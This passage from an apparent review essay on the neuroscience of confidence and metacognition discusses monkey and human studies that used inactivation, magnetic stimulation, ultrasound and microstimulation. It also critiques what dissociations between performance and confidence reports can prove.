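Kentaro Miyamoto, Rieko Setsuie and Yasushi Miyashita reported in 2022 that the longer the monkeys took to place their bets, the smaller the impairment from the injections that silenced these prefrontal areas. They propose that a slower process can partly compensate for the silenced area. Their paper, *Conversion of concept-specific decision confidence into integrative introspection in primates*, appeared in *Cell Reports*, and Neuroscience News reproduced its summary in *Brain Region Found to Play a Crucial Role in Weighing Information*.

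Bets tended to be better when the monkeys took longer to choose them after the betting targets appeared. If the timing was the same as in 2017, at least four and a half seconds had already passed between the answer on the memory test and the appearance of the targets. The monkeys apparently had not fully made up for the loss by then. Perhaps the compensating process starts only when the animal has to choose.

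The researchers propose the posterior inferior parietal lobule, a region towards the back of the brain, as the site of this process. Its activity rose when the monkey made the better bet, which was high after a correct answer and low after an error. An area with this pattern must combine information about confidence and performance, or receive a signal that already combines them.

RIKEN's *Region at back of the macaque brain weighs confidence in memories* (2022) describes a proposed sequence in which the three prefrontal areas read out confidence in different kinds of memory and the parietal region draws on all three. The parietal region then signals the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which carries out the chosen bet. The 2017 scans fit the first part of this sequence, since activity in area 9 was more closely coupled with activity in the inferior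 parietal lobule when monkeys were confident about earlier pictures.

If the parietal region normally combines signals from the prefrontal areas, it might compensate for a missing signal by relying more on the others or directly on memory areas. Confidence that a picture is new also carries some information about whether it was on the list, so a monkey could use that confidence to judge whether the picture was on the list, but less quickly. This would explain why the impairment was smaller when the monkey took its time. It would also mean that the injections blocked the usual route by which information about which answers were right influenced the bet, but did not destroy that information.

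The evidence for the parietal region's role is weaker. *Identification and disruption of neural networks for metacognition to generate strategic actions* (Miyamoto, 2023), the abstract of a talk, reports that silencing area 9 or area 10 caused less impairment the more active the parietal region was, and suggests that the region is essential for combining the signals. But a correlation with activity cannot show that a region is essential. The monkeys also chose how long to take, and may have been slower when they were more careful or more motivated. A direct test would silence the parietal region together with area 9. If the parietal region provides the compensation, slow bets should then be as poor as fast ones. An experimenter could also vary how long the monkey has to wait before betting.

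Earlier recordings had linked a different part of the parietal cortex, the lateral intraparietal area, to confidence in perception. Neurons there carried information about both the monkey's visual decision and its confidence. Miyamoto and colleagues contrast this with areas 9 and 6, where inactivation affected confidence but not recognition. They suggest that the frontal and parietal cortex may play different roles, or that monitoring a memory may differ from monitoring what one sees. They tested only memory, so they could not tell which explanation is right. In a later study, *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues examined a judgement about vision. Monkeys chose between visual tasks according to how well they were likely to do, but the researchers disrupted different prefrontal areas.

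## Prefrontal damage and stimulation studied with other measures of confidence

The prefrontal muscimol experiments all measured confidence with bets on memory, so they do not show whether the silenced areas help a monkey judge its answers or only help it turn that judgement into a bet. If the areas contribute to the judgement, disrupting them should also change other behaviour that depends on confidence. Three studies measured such behaviour, but each also used a different task and a different brain area from the 2017 experiment.

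| Study | What the monkey judged | Stand-in for confidence | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, 2019 | Where a cross had been (memory) | Speed of the answer | Lesions of upper prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | Which picture had the higher or lower resolution (perception) | Time spent waiting for a reward | Magnetic pulses over area 46d |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026 | Which way dots were moving (perception) | Choice of task in advance | Ultrasound to area 45a or 47/12o |

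### Counting fast answers as confident

In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, a monkey touched a red cross on a screen and then a blue square. After a delay, two red crosses appeared at equal distances from the square, and the monkey earned a banana-flavoured pellet by touching the one in the original position. In one version, the crosses were always far apart and the delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds. In the other, the delay was always one second and the distance between the crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres. The choice was harder when the crosses were closer together.

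Three of the monkeys had lost the superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the outer part of area 9 and the upper parts of areas 46 and 9/46. Their lesions therefore probably covered the spot where muscimol had impaired bets on earlier pictures. Another three had lost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, which earlier research had linked to valuing options and to confidence in decisions about smells. Seven monkeys had no surgery, though one did not complete the version with varying distances. The monkeys with lesions did the tasks an average of 22 months after surgery, so their brains had plenty of time to adapt.

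These monkeys had not been trained to report confidence, so Kwok and colleagues split each monkey's answers at its median response time, counted the faster half as high confidence and the slower half as low, and calculated φ and meta-d′/d′ from these labels as if they were bets.

When the distance between the crosses varied, the monkeys without surgery and those with orbitofrontal lesions were more accurate when they answered quickly. The monkeys with dorsolateral lesions were about equally accurate whether they answered quickly or slowly (P = 0.70). Their meta-d′/d′ was lower than that of the monkeys without surgery (P = 0.034, one-sided), and φ gave a similar result. When the delay varied instead, the groups did not differ on either measure.

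Each lesion group had only three animals, so individual scores matter. Each monkey completed about 210 trials in the version with varying distances, and Kwok and colleagues discarded a fifth of these because the monkey was slow to touch the blue square. They compared each monkey's score with 1,000 scores obtained by randomly re-pairing its answers and speeds. Only two of the six monkeys without surgery had a φ higher than 95 per cent of their random scores. On meta-d′/d′, one monkey with a dorsolateral lesion ranked higher against its random scores than two of the monkeys without surgery. The group difference may well be real, but it depends on a link between speed and accuracy that was weak even in the monkeys without surgery.

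The evidence that memory was intact is also weaker in this version. The groups' accuracy was very similar when the delay varied (P = 0.76), but the difference only just missed significance when the distance varied (P = 0.061). With so few animals, a nonsignificant difference is poor evidence that the groups remembered the positions equally well. Meta-d′/d′ partly adjusts for unequal performance, but φ doesn't.

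It is also unclear whether the deficit was specific to the version with varying distances. A direct test of whether the dorsolateral lesions had a larger effect in that version gave P = 0.080 for meta-d′/d′ and P = 0.21 for φ. Kwok and colleagues suggest that monkeys need the dorsolateral cortex when spatial difficulty changes from trial to trial and they have to keep reassessing how well they are doing. This explanation is reasonable, but the data do not firmly establish the difference between tasks that it is meant to explain.

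Kwok and colleagues describe their results as a double dissociation, drawing on an older task in which the same animals matched shapes by a rule that changed without warning. The monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions did badly on that task. Those with dorsolateral lesions performed normally, and their faster answers were still more accurate than their slower ones. The contrast is therefore between monitoring memory for a position and updating a rule, and it does not show that one lesion impairs confidence and spares memory while another does the reverse.

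### Why speed is not a report

Response time is a property of the answer itself, whereas a bet is a separate response. A monkey can answer faster when it is right without monitoring its own performance, because answers on easy trials tend to be both fast and correct. Suppose a monkey gets 95 of 100 easy trials and 60 of 100 hard ones right. It answers quickly on 80 of the easy trials and 20 of the hard ones, but on trials of equal difficulty its speed is unrelated to its accuracy. It will be right on 88 per cent of its fast answers and 67 per cent of its slow ones, which gives a correlation (φ) of 0.25 between speed and accuracy.

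To deal with this problem, Kwok and colleagues split the response times separately at each distance between the crosses. The difference between the groups remained significant for φ (P = 0.008) but not for either version of meta-d′/d′ (P = 0.091 and 0.14). They point out that there were few trials at each distance, which would make these scores less reliable.

Difficulty could also explain why no deficit appeared when the delay varied. Longer delays made the monkeys slower and less accurate, which links speed to accuracy without any monitoring and could hide the kind of loss Kwok and colleagues were looking for. Varying the distance changed the monkeys' accuracy but did not reliably change their speed.

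A lesion might also weaken the link between speed and accuracy while leaving confidence intact. If it made the monkeys' attention or reaching movements more variable, more of the fast answers would be fast for reasons unrelated to memory. Kwok and colleagues checked that the groups did not trade speed for accuracy differently, but they compared averages, which would not reveal extra variability from trial to trial.

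Response time has one advantage over bets. Because the monkeys never learned a confidence response, they could not have learned to base it on an irrelevant cue, and no opt-out competed with the answers. Kwok and colleagues accept that their measure may mix confidence with other processes, and say that their results mainly concern "implicit" metacognitive accuracy. They found that response speed carried less information about accuracy after dorsolateral lesions. This is compatible with the betting results, but it doesn't show that the monkeys themselves were worse at telling which of their answers were right. The monkeys also never reported their confidence, so the results are not evidence that they reported not knowing.

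### Waiting that no longer tracks accuracy

Waiting time is a better measure, because the monkey gives up time by waiting. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, two macaques, Neptune and Uranus, chose between two pictures by their resolution and then had to wait between about 5 and 11 seconds for water. The experiment tested confidence in perception, so it cannot directly confirm the muscimol results on memory.

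The experimenters delivered the magnetic pulse over right area 46d either just after the pictures appeared or just after the monkey answered. On half of the 20 days, they turned the coil by 90 degrees as a sham.

Compared with the sham, the early pulse lowered meta-d′/d′ in both monkeys (P = 0.002 for Neptune and 0.013 for Uranus). The late pulse had no reliable effect in either (P = 0.77 and 0.41). Cai and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the pulse's timing, and it did in both monkeys.

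Their analysis of individual trials shows the size of the change more clearly. The table gives the increase in the odds of a correct answer for each extra second the monkey was willing to wait, calculated from their fitted models.

| Time of the pulse | Neptune, sham | Neptune, stimulated | Uranus, sham | Uranus, stimulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the pictures appeared | 16% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
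| After the answer | 16% | 17% | 19% | 25% |

Normally, a longer wait meant that the answer was more likely to be right, but after an early pulse, the length of the wait had almost no relation to accuracy.

Yet the monkeys waited about as long on average as they did in the sham sessions. A monkey that had become less confident or less patient would have waited less overall. The monkeys' confidence bias stayed roughly the same while their metacognitive sensitivity fell. This loss of sensitivity also produced some of the behaviour that the phrase "perform correctly but report not knowing" describes. When the monkeys gave up before the required time, their answers were right more often than in the sham sessions, so they were abandoning rewards they had earned.

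The early pulse also removed another sign that waiting reflects confidence. In the distance model described for the pulvinar, a clearer stimulus should make a monkey more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, because noise rarely pushes strong evidence far onto the wrong side of the boundary. For example, if the average value of *s* rises from 1 to 2, the average distance from the boundary rises from 1.29 to 2.06 after correct answers but falls from 0.53 to 0.37 after errors. In the sham sessions, the monkeys fit this pattern, waiting longer after correct answers and giving up sooner after errors as the difference in resolution grew. After an early pulse, neither monkey's waits reliably followed it.

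### Accuracy under a staircase

The monkeys' accuracy, which averaged about 82 per cent, did not reliably change either, but Cai and colleagues used a staircase, a procedure that adjusts the difficulty according to the animal's recent answers. If the pulse had impaired the monkeys' vision, the staircase would have compensated with easier pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures is a better test than overall accuracy. The pictures clearly did not become easier for Neptune (P = 0.80), but for Uranus the difference in resolution came closer to a reliable change (P = 0.074). Accuracy at a given level of difficulty did not reliably change in either monkey. So the pulse probably did not impair perception, though the evidence is stronger for Neptune.

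The late pulse tests timing and also serves as a control. It came much closer to the wait than the early pulse did but did not disturb the link between waiting and accuracy, so the click and feel of the coil are unlikely to explain the early pulse's effect.

Cai and colleagues infer that area 46d contributes to confidence while the decision is forming. They tested only two pulse times, so they could not determine when this contribution begins or ends. An early pulse may also have disturbed a signal that other areas later use to set the waiting time. But the result counts against the idea that area 46d matters only for carrying out the confidence report, because the late pulse should then have been more disruptive.

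It is uncertain whether the same pulse would affect confidence in memory. In a separate experiment without stimulation, four monkeys did the resolution task and also judged which of two frames had come earlier in a film clip. Daily accuracy on the two tasks was correlated (r = 0.27), but meta-d′/d′ was not reliably correlated (r = 0.11). Cai and colleagues take this and related comparisons as evidence that the monkeys' metacognition differs between perception and memory. The low correlation is weak support for that, because each score came from about 100 trials, and noise in the scores would lower the correlation even if both tasks used the same ability.

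### When waiting began to follow response time

Under sham stimulation, the monkeys' waiting times did not reliably correlate with how quickly they had answered. After an early pulse over area 46d, they tended to wait less after slower answers (r = −0.195, P < 0.001). This correlation was reliably stronger than under sham stimulation (P = 0.025), and no similar correlation appeared with the late pulse.

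Cai and colleagues interpret this as a possible change of strategy, in which a monkey that had lost its usual sense of whether it was right used its own slowness as an outward cue instead. Subias and colleagues repeat this interpretation in their review and suggest that monkeys rely on outward cues only when they cannot introspect.

The correlation of −0.195 needs explaining, but it is small. Response time accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in waiting time. It was also a poor guide to accuracy in these sessions, with a correlation of −0.086. If waiting time depended on accuracy only through response time, their correlation would be about 0.195 × 0.086, or 0.017. A monkey that switched to using response time as a cue would therefore have restored almost none of the lost link between waiting time and accuracy, which is consistent with the zeros in the table.

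The pulse might instead have affected both how fast the monkey answered and how long it waited. Its effect on the brain probably varied from trial to trial, and when it was stronger, the monkey may have answered more slowly and given up sooner without noticing its own response time. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the monkey answer early on some trials and late on others, regardless of difficulty. If monkeys use response time as a cue, they should give up sooner after the delayed answers.

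The sham result also matters for the lesion study, in which Kwok and colleagues used response time to measure confidence. The later paper treats response time as an alternative to introspection, although Sze Chai Kwok and Yudian Cai worked on both. Intact monkeys tended to answer faster and wait longer when they were right, but their faster answers did not reliably go with longer waits. The same was true in the experiment without stimulation, which included a memory task. Response time was therefore a poor measure of whatever made those monkeys wait. The monkeys in the lesion study did a different memory task, in which speed may have been a better guide to confidence, but nobody compared the two there.

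### Choosing a test in advance

In a 2026 experiment by Miyamoto and colleagues, monkeys had to predict their performance before answering. On each trial, the monkey chose one of two displays of moving dots and then judged whether the dots in that display were moving left or right. In the white display, a correct answer always earned juice, but the proportion of dots moving together ranged from 3 to 75 per cent, so the monkey's chance of juice depended on its accuracy. In the blue display, all the dots moved together and the monkey almost always answered correctly, but the probability that a correct answer would earn juice ranged from 10 to 90 per cent and was indicated by the number of dots.

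A monkey should choose the white display when its chance of judging that display correctly is higher than the probability shown by the blue one. If it expects to be right 75 per cent of the time, it should prefer white to a blue display showing 60 per cent, but not to one showing 90 per cent. To stop the monkey from working out the answer while choosing, the experimenters rotated the chosen display by 90 degrees in either direction before the monkey had to respond.

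Four macaques learned to do this, though less well than people. All four chose the white display more often when it was the better option. But one monkey became more likely to choose it as the monkey's own chance of success rose only when at least a quarter of the dots moved together. Overall, the monkeys gave more weight to the stated probability than to their likely accuracy, whereas people gave the two similar weight.

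A monkey could make such choices without assessing itself, by learning from past rewards how much each kind of white display was worth. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared trials with equally difficult white displays. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the white display over a high stated probability than over a low one (P = 0.013). This suggests that they turned down a good alternative when they were more likely to succeed on that particular trial. The result is fairly good evidence that they were not simply using a fixed value for each display, but they may have been responding to how clear the dots happened to look or how alert they were, without any richer knowledge of their own abilities.

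### Ultrasound over two prefrontal areas

Brain scans had linked the monkeys' likely accuracy to activity in area 45a, on the lower outer side of the prefrontal cortex, and the stated probability to activity in area 47/12o, next to the orbitofrontal cortex. Miyamoto and colleagues then used ultrasound to disrupt each area on both sides of the brain in three monkeys. The 80 sessions included sham stimulation and ultrasound to a parietal area not involved in the task.

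Disrupting area 45a changed how the monkeys' likely accuracy affected their choices. After sham stimulation, they were more likely to choose the white display when they had a better chance of judging it correctly. After ultrasound, they were less likely to choose it in those cases (P = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the difference). Disrupting area 47/12o reduced the influence of the stated probability (P = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵). Direct comparisons confirmed that area 45a mattered more for the use of likely accuracy and area 47/12o more for the use of the stated probability. Ultrasound to either area left d′ for dot direction unchanged (P = 0.70).

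The effects of stimulating the two areas were less distinct when both displays were blue and the monkeys only had to compare two stated probabilities. As expected, ultrasound to area 47/12o made these choices worse than in the control sessions (P = 0.029). Ultrasound to area 45a had an effect that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.076), but the two effects were not reliably different (P = 0.64). Area 45a may therefore also contribute to choices that do not depend on the monkey's accuracy.

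Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that disrupting area 45a left the monkeys without a reliable estimate of how likely they were to succeed, which made them averse to the white display. This does not fully explain the reversal. A monkey without such an estimate should have treated easy and hard white displays alike, but these monkeys mainly avoided the easy ones, and their choices about the hard ones changed little. Some information about difficulty must still have influenced their choices, although in the wrong direction.

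Like an opt-out, the advance choice doesn't show what the monkey would have done on a test it declined. After ultrasound disrupted area 45a, the monkeys turned down many displays that they would probably have judged correctly, but the experimenters measured accuracy only on the displays the monkeys chose. If ultrasound changed which displays they chose, the d′ comparison may be between trials of unequal difficulty. Presenting some white displays without an alternative would give a cleaner measure of performance, and having the monkeys bet after answering would show whether area 45a also matters for judging a decision already made.

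## What a dissociation proves about separate mechanisms

When an animal keeps answering correctly but its reports change, it is tempting to conclude that its brain produces answers with one mechanism and judges them with another. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A manipulation of the brain leaves performance on a task unchanged.
2. The same manipulation changes the subject's report.
3. The report normally depends on an internal state that tracks how likely the subject is to be right.
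4. Therefore, that state has a mechanism separate from the one that produces performance.

The argument for separate mechanisms does not apply to the monkeys without V1, because their "no light" response was not a confidence report. Confidence reports can also change without a change in confidence. After pulvinar inactivation, monkeys opted out more often, but they may have been as confident as before and wanted to be surer before taking the test.

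There is good evidence that some bets and opt-outs track accuracy. A monkey could learn to decline hard displays without judging its own answers, but this would not help it when every display is the same. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, cite an experiment in which monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on compulsory ones, even when the moving dots were exact replays. Their decisions to decline must have depended on something inside the animal that varied from trial to trial.

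### Showing that performance did not change

Researchers usually support the claim of unchanged performance with a non-significant test result. Such a result shows only that they did not detect a change, and with two animals and a few sessions they can easily miss one.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the experimenters choose a margin, the largest change in performance they would treat as negligible. They must then show that the true change is smaller than this margin in both directions. In practice, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change must lie within the margin.

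Suppose the change in d′ after an injection varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the experimenters choose a margin of 0.2. With nine sessions, the interval extends 0.28 to either side of the average, so the experiment fails the test even if the measured average change is exactly zero. It would need at least 16 sessions to pass with a measured average of zero, and about 45 to have an 80% chance of passing if the drug has no effect. Even then, the result would apply only to the animals tested.

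Miyamoto and colleagues ran nine sessions for each brain area in their 2017 muscimol experiment. The average changes in recognition performance (d′) were all within 0.77 standard errors of zero. If the largest change was a decrease, its confidence interval would include decreases of up to 2.6 standard errors. The data are therefore compatible with either unchanged recognition or a modest impairment.

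### When the harder task fails first

A bet may be more demanding than the answer it follows. The monkey must keep some record of how the decision went, remember what the symbols mean and consider the payoffs. Suppose that recognising a picture takes 50 per cent of an animal's attention and placing a sensible bet takes 80 per cent. Damage that leaves it with 70 per cent will spoil the bets and spare recognition, although both depend on the same resource. A very easy memory test would produce a similar pattern, because a mild impairment would hardly lower the score.

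Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in the 1950s, to avoid mistaking a difference in difficulty for separate mechanisms. The standard example comes from memory. The patient H.M., who lost the inner parts of both temporal lobes in an operation, could repeat a string of digits immediately but could not retain new events. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington later described K.F., who could learn and retain new material but could repeat only one or two spoken digits. If long-term memory were simply harder than immediate repetition, K.F. should have been worse at it than H.M.

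Silencing prefrontal areas 9 and 6 had opposite effects on monkeys' bets about earlier pictures and about the last one, so the results can't be explained by one kind of bet being harder than the other. However, no injection impaired recognition while sparing the bets, so the difference between remembering and betting could still be partly because betting is harder. The monkeys still bet normally on pictures they hadn't seen, using the same symbols and payoffs, which counts against this explanation.

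A double dissociation does not guarantee separate mechanisms either. Shallice pointed out that damage to different parts of one continuous system can produce the same pattern. For example, damage to either half of V1 impairs vision on the opposite side, but both halves do the same job. Areas 9 and 6 might likewise do the same job for different memories.

### One signal read out twice

A simple model shows why the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. On each trial, the subject receives a single piece of evidence, *x*, about which of two answers is right. It comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 if one answer is right and −1 if the other is. The subject follows two rules:

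choice = the sign of *x*

high bet if |*x*| > 1

This applies the distance model described for the pulvinar to bets. When the mean is +1, the subject is right on the 84 per cent of trials where *x* is above zero. It bets high on the 50 per cent of trials with *x* above 1 and the 2.3 per cent with *x* below −1. Its accuracy after high bets is therefore 50 / 52.3, or about 96 per cent. After low bets it is 34.1 / 47.7, or about 72 per cent.

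Now suppose that damage adds noise only to the bet. The subject bets high if |*x*| + *n* > 1, where *n* is a random number with a mean of zero. The choice still follows the sign of *x*, so the subject gives the same answer on every trial as before.

| Standard deviation of the noise in the bet | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy after high bets | Accuracy after low bets | High bets | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
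| 0 | 84% | 96% | 72% | 52% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 77% | 54% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 84% | 87% | 81% | 52% | 0.07 |
| Extremely large | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% | 0 |

The subject's performance does not change, but its bets gradually stop tracking its accuracy. Its overall tendency to bet high hardly changes. An experimenter would see a selective loss of metacognitive sensitivity, even though the subject never had a second body of evidence about its own performance. The damage affected only how the size of *x* influenced the bet.

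Whether this counts as a "separate mechanism" depends on what the phrase means. The subject needs some process to turn the strength of the evidence into a bet, and the damage shows that the choice doesn't require that process. This is a discovery about the brain, but a much weaker one than finding a system that examines the subject's decisions and forms its own estimate of whether they were right.

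The same model can produce the opposite failure. If the subject's hand slips on a fifth of trials and it answers at random on those trials, its accuracy falls to 77 per cent, but it still bets high 52 per cent of the time. Together, the two kinds of damage look like a double dissociation between performance and how often the subject bets high, although a single signal drives both the answers and the bets. The bets do separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well, because they aren't adjusted for the slips.

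The case for a second source of information would be stronger if bets tracked accuracy more closely than the evidence behind the choice allows. In the model, meta-d′/d′ cannot reliably exceed 1. If a subject's ratio reliably exceeded 1, the bet must have used information that the choice did not, such as evidence that arrived after the answer. The inactivation studies instead found losses of sensitivity, which a damaged readout can explain.

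The model also helps researchers choose a margin for an equivalence test. Weaker evidence alone can lower φ, but to halve it, from 0.33 to about 0.16, the mean of *x* would have to drop from 1 to about 0.35, which would reduce accuracy from 84 to 64 per cent. Even a small monkey study has a good chance of excluding a loss that large. If the model is roughly right, researchers who find a large fall in φ need to show only that accuracy fell far too little to explain it, not that accuracy was exactly unchanged. Opt-out rates need a separate calculation because they respond differently to weaker evidence.

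### Changing the evidence itself

If one signal drives both the choice and the confidence report, altering that signal should change both, and the change in one should predict the change in the other. Fetsch and colleagues tested this in MT (also called V5) and MST, two neighbouring visual areas that respond to motion.

Two monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. On a random half of trials, they could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead of answering. This sure-bet option appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared, so the monkeys had good reason to decide on a direction first. On half of all trials, a weak electric current stimulated a cluster of neurons that respond most strongly to one of the directions. The reward still depended on the dots' actual motion.

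The current made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often, about as much as if an extra 11 per cent of the dots had been moving that way. It also made them take the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when the dots moved the other way. Across the 63 sites that Fetsch and colleagues stimulated, the shifts in choice and in sure bets correlated at 0.87.

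The monkeys took the sure bet slightly less often when the current was on, even though it produced a pattern of activity unlike anything that normal vision produces, which might have made them unsure. Fetsch and colleagues also used a model in which a single running total of evidence determines both the choice of direction and whether to take the sure bet. They estimated the effect of the current from the sure bets alone, then used that estimate to predict which directions the monkeys would choose on stimulated trials. The predictions closely matched the data.

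Under stimulation, the monkeys also became about 17 per cent less sensitive to motion, yet they took fewer sure bets when the display was most ambiguous, which indicates more confidence. Added noise in the shared evidence explains this apparent dissociation. In the worked example, doubling the standard deviation of *x* lowers accuracy from 84 to 69 per cent and raises high bets from 52 to 66 per cent. High bets rise because the noise often pushes the evidence past the subject's unchanged threshold, sometimes on the wrong side of zero.

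At eight sites, a much stronger current, which activated neurons with many preferred directions, made the monkeys worse at the task and raised the share of sure bets from 45 to 49 per cent. An inability to report lower confidence therefore doesn't explain why the monkeys didn't make more sure bets under the weak current.

### Silencing the evidence

Fetsch's group then did the reverse in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They gave neurons in MT a light-sensitive protein and used red light to silence small clusters of them while two monkeys did the same kind of task. When the light reduced activity by more than 45 per cent, choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 per cent of the dots (P = 0.001). Sure bets shifted the same way by 2.9 per cent (P = 0.03).

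In the first 500 trials of the longer sessions, the shifts were 3.5 per cent for choices and 3.8 per cent for sure bets, but later both were close to zero. The light was still silencing the neurons, so other parts of the brain had probably adjusted how they used the signals from MT. This took between 10 and 40 minutes.

Because such compensation is possible, unchanged performance alone does not prove that an area has no role in performance. In muscimol experiments, testing often begins half an hour or more after the injection. If the brain can adjust to a silenced area that quickly, an animal may perform normally even though the area usually contributes to the task. Nobody has shown that the same adjustment happens after prefrontal or pulvinar injections, and the brain may compensate more easily for the loss of a small cluster of neurons than for the loss of a whole area.

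There were also hints that choice and confidence might be partly separable. The effect on sure bets faded sooner than the effect on choices and briefly appeared to reverse, though the reversal was not statistically reliable (P = 0.14). *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* leaves this possibility to further work.

Both experiments changed the evidence early, before the brain had turned it into a choice or a bet. They make it likely that choice and confidence share a source, at least for judgements about motion, but they do not show that the later stages are all shared. Damage to a later stage could still disrupt the bets and spare the choices. The magnetic pulses over area 46d seem to have worked this way when they broke the link between waiting time and accuracy. The prefrontal injections that impaired bets on memory are compatible with the same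 account, but the Fetsch experiments did not test memory.

### Deciding and betting at the same time

In most betting tasks, the animal bets after it answers, which may encourage it to put off assessing its confidence. In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch had two monkeys report their answer and their bet with a single eye movement. Each of four targets paired a direction of motion, left or right, with a high or low bet, and the monkey could look at one whenever it was ready. A high bet earned more juice if the answer was right and brought a delay of two to three seconds if it was wrong.

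A serial account holds that the monkey settles on a direction and then gathers evidence for the bet, while a parallel account holds that it does both at once. The behaviour favoured the parallel account, because random fluctuations in the dots influenced both the choice and the bet, whether they came early or late in the display. A parallel model also fitted both monkeys' responses better than a serial one.

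In the simple distance model, a subject should be less confident in its errors when the stimulus is clearer, and the waiting times in the area 46d study followed this pattern. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch found the opposite, with high bets after errors becoming more common as the motion grew stronger. They suggest that confidence in such errors normally drops because the subject has time to reconsider, and their monkeys had almost none. The worked example is limited because it leaves out time. A single signal that builds up over time gives different predictions depending on when the subject has to report.

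In the parallel model, evidence for each direction adds up in a separate running total, and the first total to reach a limit determines the choice. Confidence depends on how far the other total has risen and how much time has passed. The choice and the bet therefore depend on different features of the same evidence, so damage could affect one feature more than the other.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch also recorded from 407 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area. Activity there began to predict the choice and the bet at about the same time, roughly 200 milliseconds after the dots started moving. Neurons that predicted one better tended to predict the other better, though the correlations were low (0.18 and 0.21 in the two monkeys). There was no sign of two distinct groups of neurons. When the activity predicted the choice more strongly, it was also more likely to predict a high bet.

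These recordings are good evidence that one population of neurons carries both kinds of information. They cannot show whether either report depends on those neurons, because the experiment did not disrupt them. They also do not rule out later processing, because the neurons predicted the choice best just before the eye movement and the bet best about 100 milliseconds after it.

Researchers have compared similar models in people who chose a direction and then reported their confidence. As its title indicates, *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports* favours explaining confidence by a continuation of the choice process rather than by a separate one. So even a later report need not have its own source of evidence.

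### Attempts to disrupt confidence in people

People can say how confident they are, so studies of people avoid some of the doubts about what a monkey's bet means, but their results have been difficult to replicate. Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues reported the best-known dissociation in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness* (2010). They used rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain in twenty volunteers. The volunteers then judged which side of a briefly flashed display held a diamond and which held a square, and rated how clearly they had seen it.

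A staircase kept accuracy near 75 per cent. Meta-d′ fell relative to d′ by about 0.4 more after real stimulation than after a sham. The volunteers needed less contrast to maintain that accuracy after both real and sham stimulation, so there was no obvious sign that the pulses had impaired their vision.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate this twice. They asked participants about confidence instead of clarity, and compared prefrontal stimulation with stimulation at the top of the head, which feels more like prefrontal stimulation than a sham does. In the first experiment, they tested 90 people in five groups. After exclusions, 12 people remained in the prefrontal group and 12 in the control group. The two groups differed by only 0.06, in the opposite direction to the original result.

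In the second experiment, three of the 17 participants with usable data got worse by at least the expected amount after prefrontal stimulation, but four got better by as much. When these seven came back for control stimulation, six again changed by more than 0.4, up or down. A person's score can evidently shift by the size of the original effect between blocks of trials, with or without prefrontal stimulation.

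Besides reporting non-significant tests, Bor and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect of the size in the 2010 study with how well they fit no effect. For the combined experiments it was 0.34, so the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect. Like an equivalence test, this provides direct evidence for a null result, but the evidence is fairly weak.

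### Which participants count

Bor and colleagues excluded people who gave one kind of response on almost every trial of a given type, because such responses make the formula for meta-d′ unstable. This removed 27 of the 90 volunteers in their first experiment. The same rule would have removed 13 of the 20 participants in the 2010 study.

Ruby, Maniscalco (who co-wrote the 2010 study) and Peters argued that the exclusions were unnecessary. In their simulations, keeping the participants who would have been excluded did not increase false positives. They also pointed out that the first replication experiment found a significant impairment when everyone was included.

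In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue that a score that no longer measures metacognition should be left out, whatever effect this has on false positives. They add that the significant result came mainly from an unexpected improvement in the control group. It also disappeared when they calculated meta-d′ by two other methods, even with all participants included (P = 0.66 and 0.65). This last point is the most persuasive, since a real impairment should not depend so heavily on the method of calculation. But with 12 people per group, the replication could easily have missed a smaller effect, and Bor and colleagues accept that the pulses may have been too weak to change metacognition.

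Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* compared the effects of stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex and an area that processes touch in the same people, and concluded that the prefrontal area contributes to metacognition about faces. *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022) called the evidence from brain stimulation inconsistent and planned a further test with real and illusory figures. *DLPFC PPC cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023) reports that the effects differed between the two kinds of figure and that earlier findings with real figures did not replicate.

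Permanent damage avoids the worry that the stimulation was too weak. Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2014) studied seven patients with lesions of the anterior prefrontal cortex. According to Bor and colleagues, these patients had poorer metacognition about perception, but not about memory, than patients with temporal lobe lesions. This dissociation between two kinds of metacognition suggests that the prefrontal damage did not simply make every confidence judgement harder. With only seven patients, the study is weak evidence about how the two kinds are organised in people generally. It also leaves open whether the patients had lost a separate mechanism for monitoring their perception or only part of the process that turns what they saw into a confidence report.

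## Whether one can know what one denies knowing

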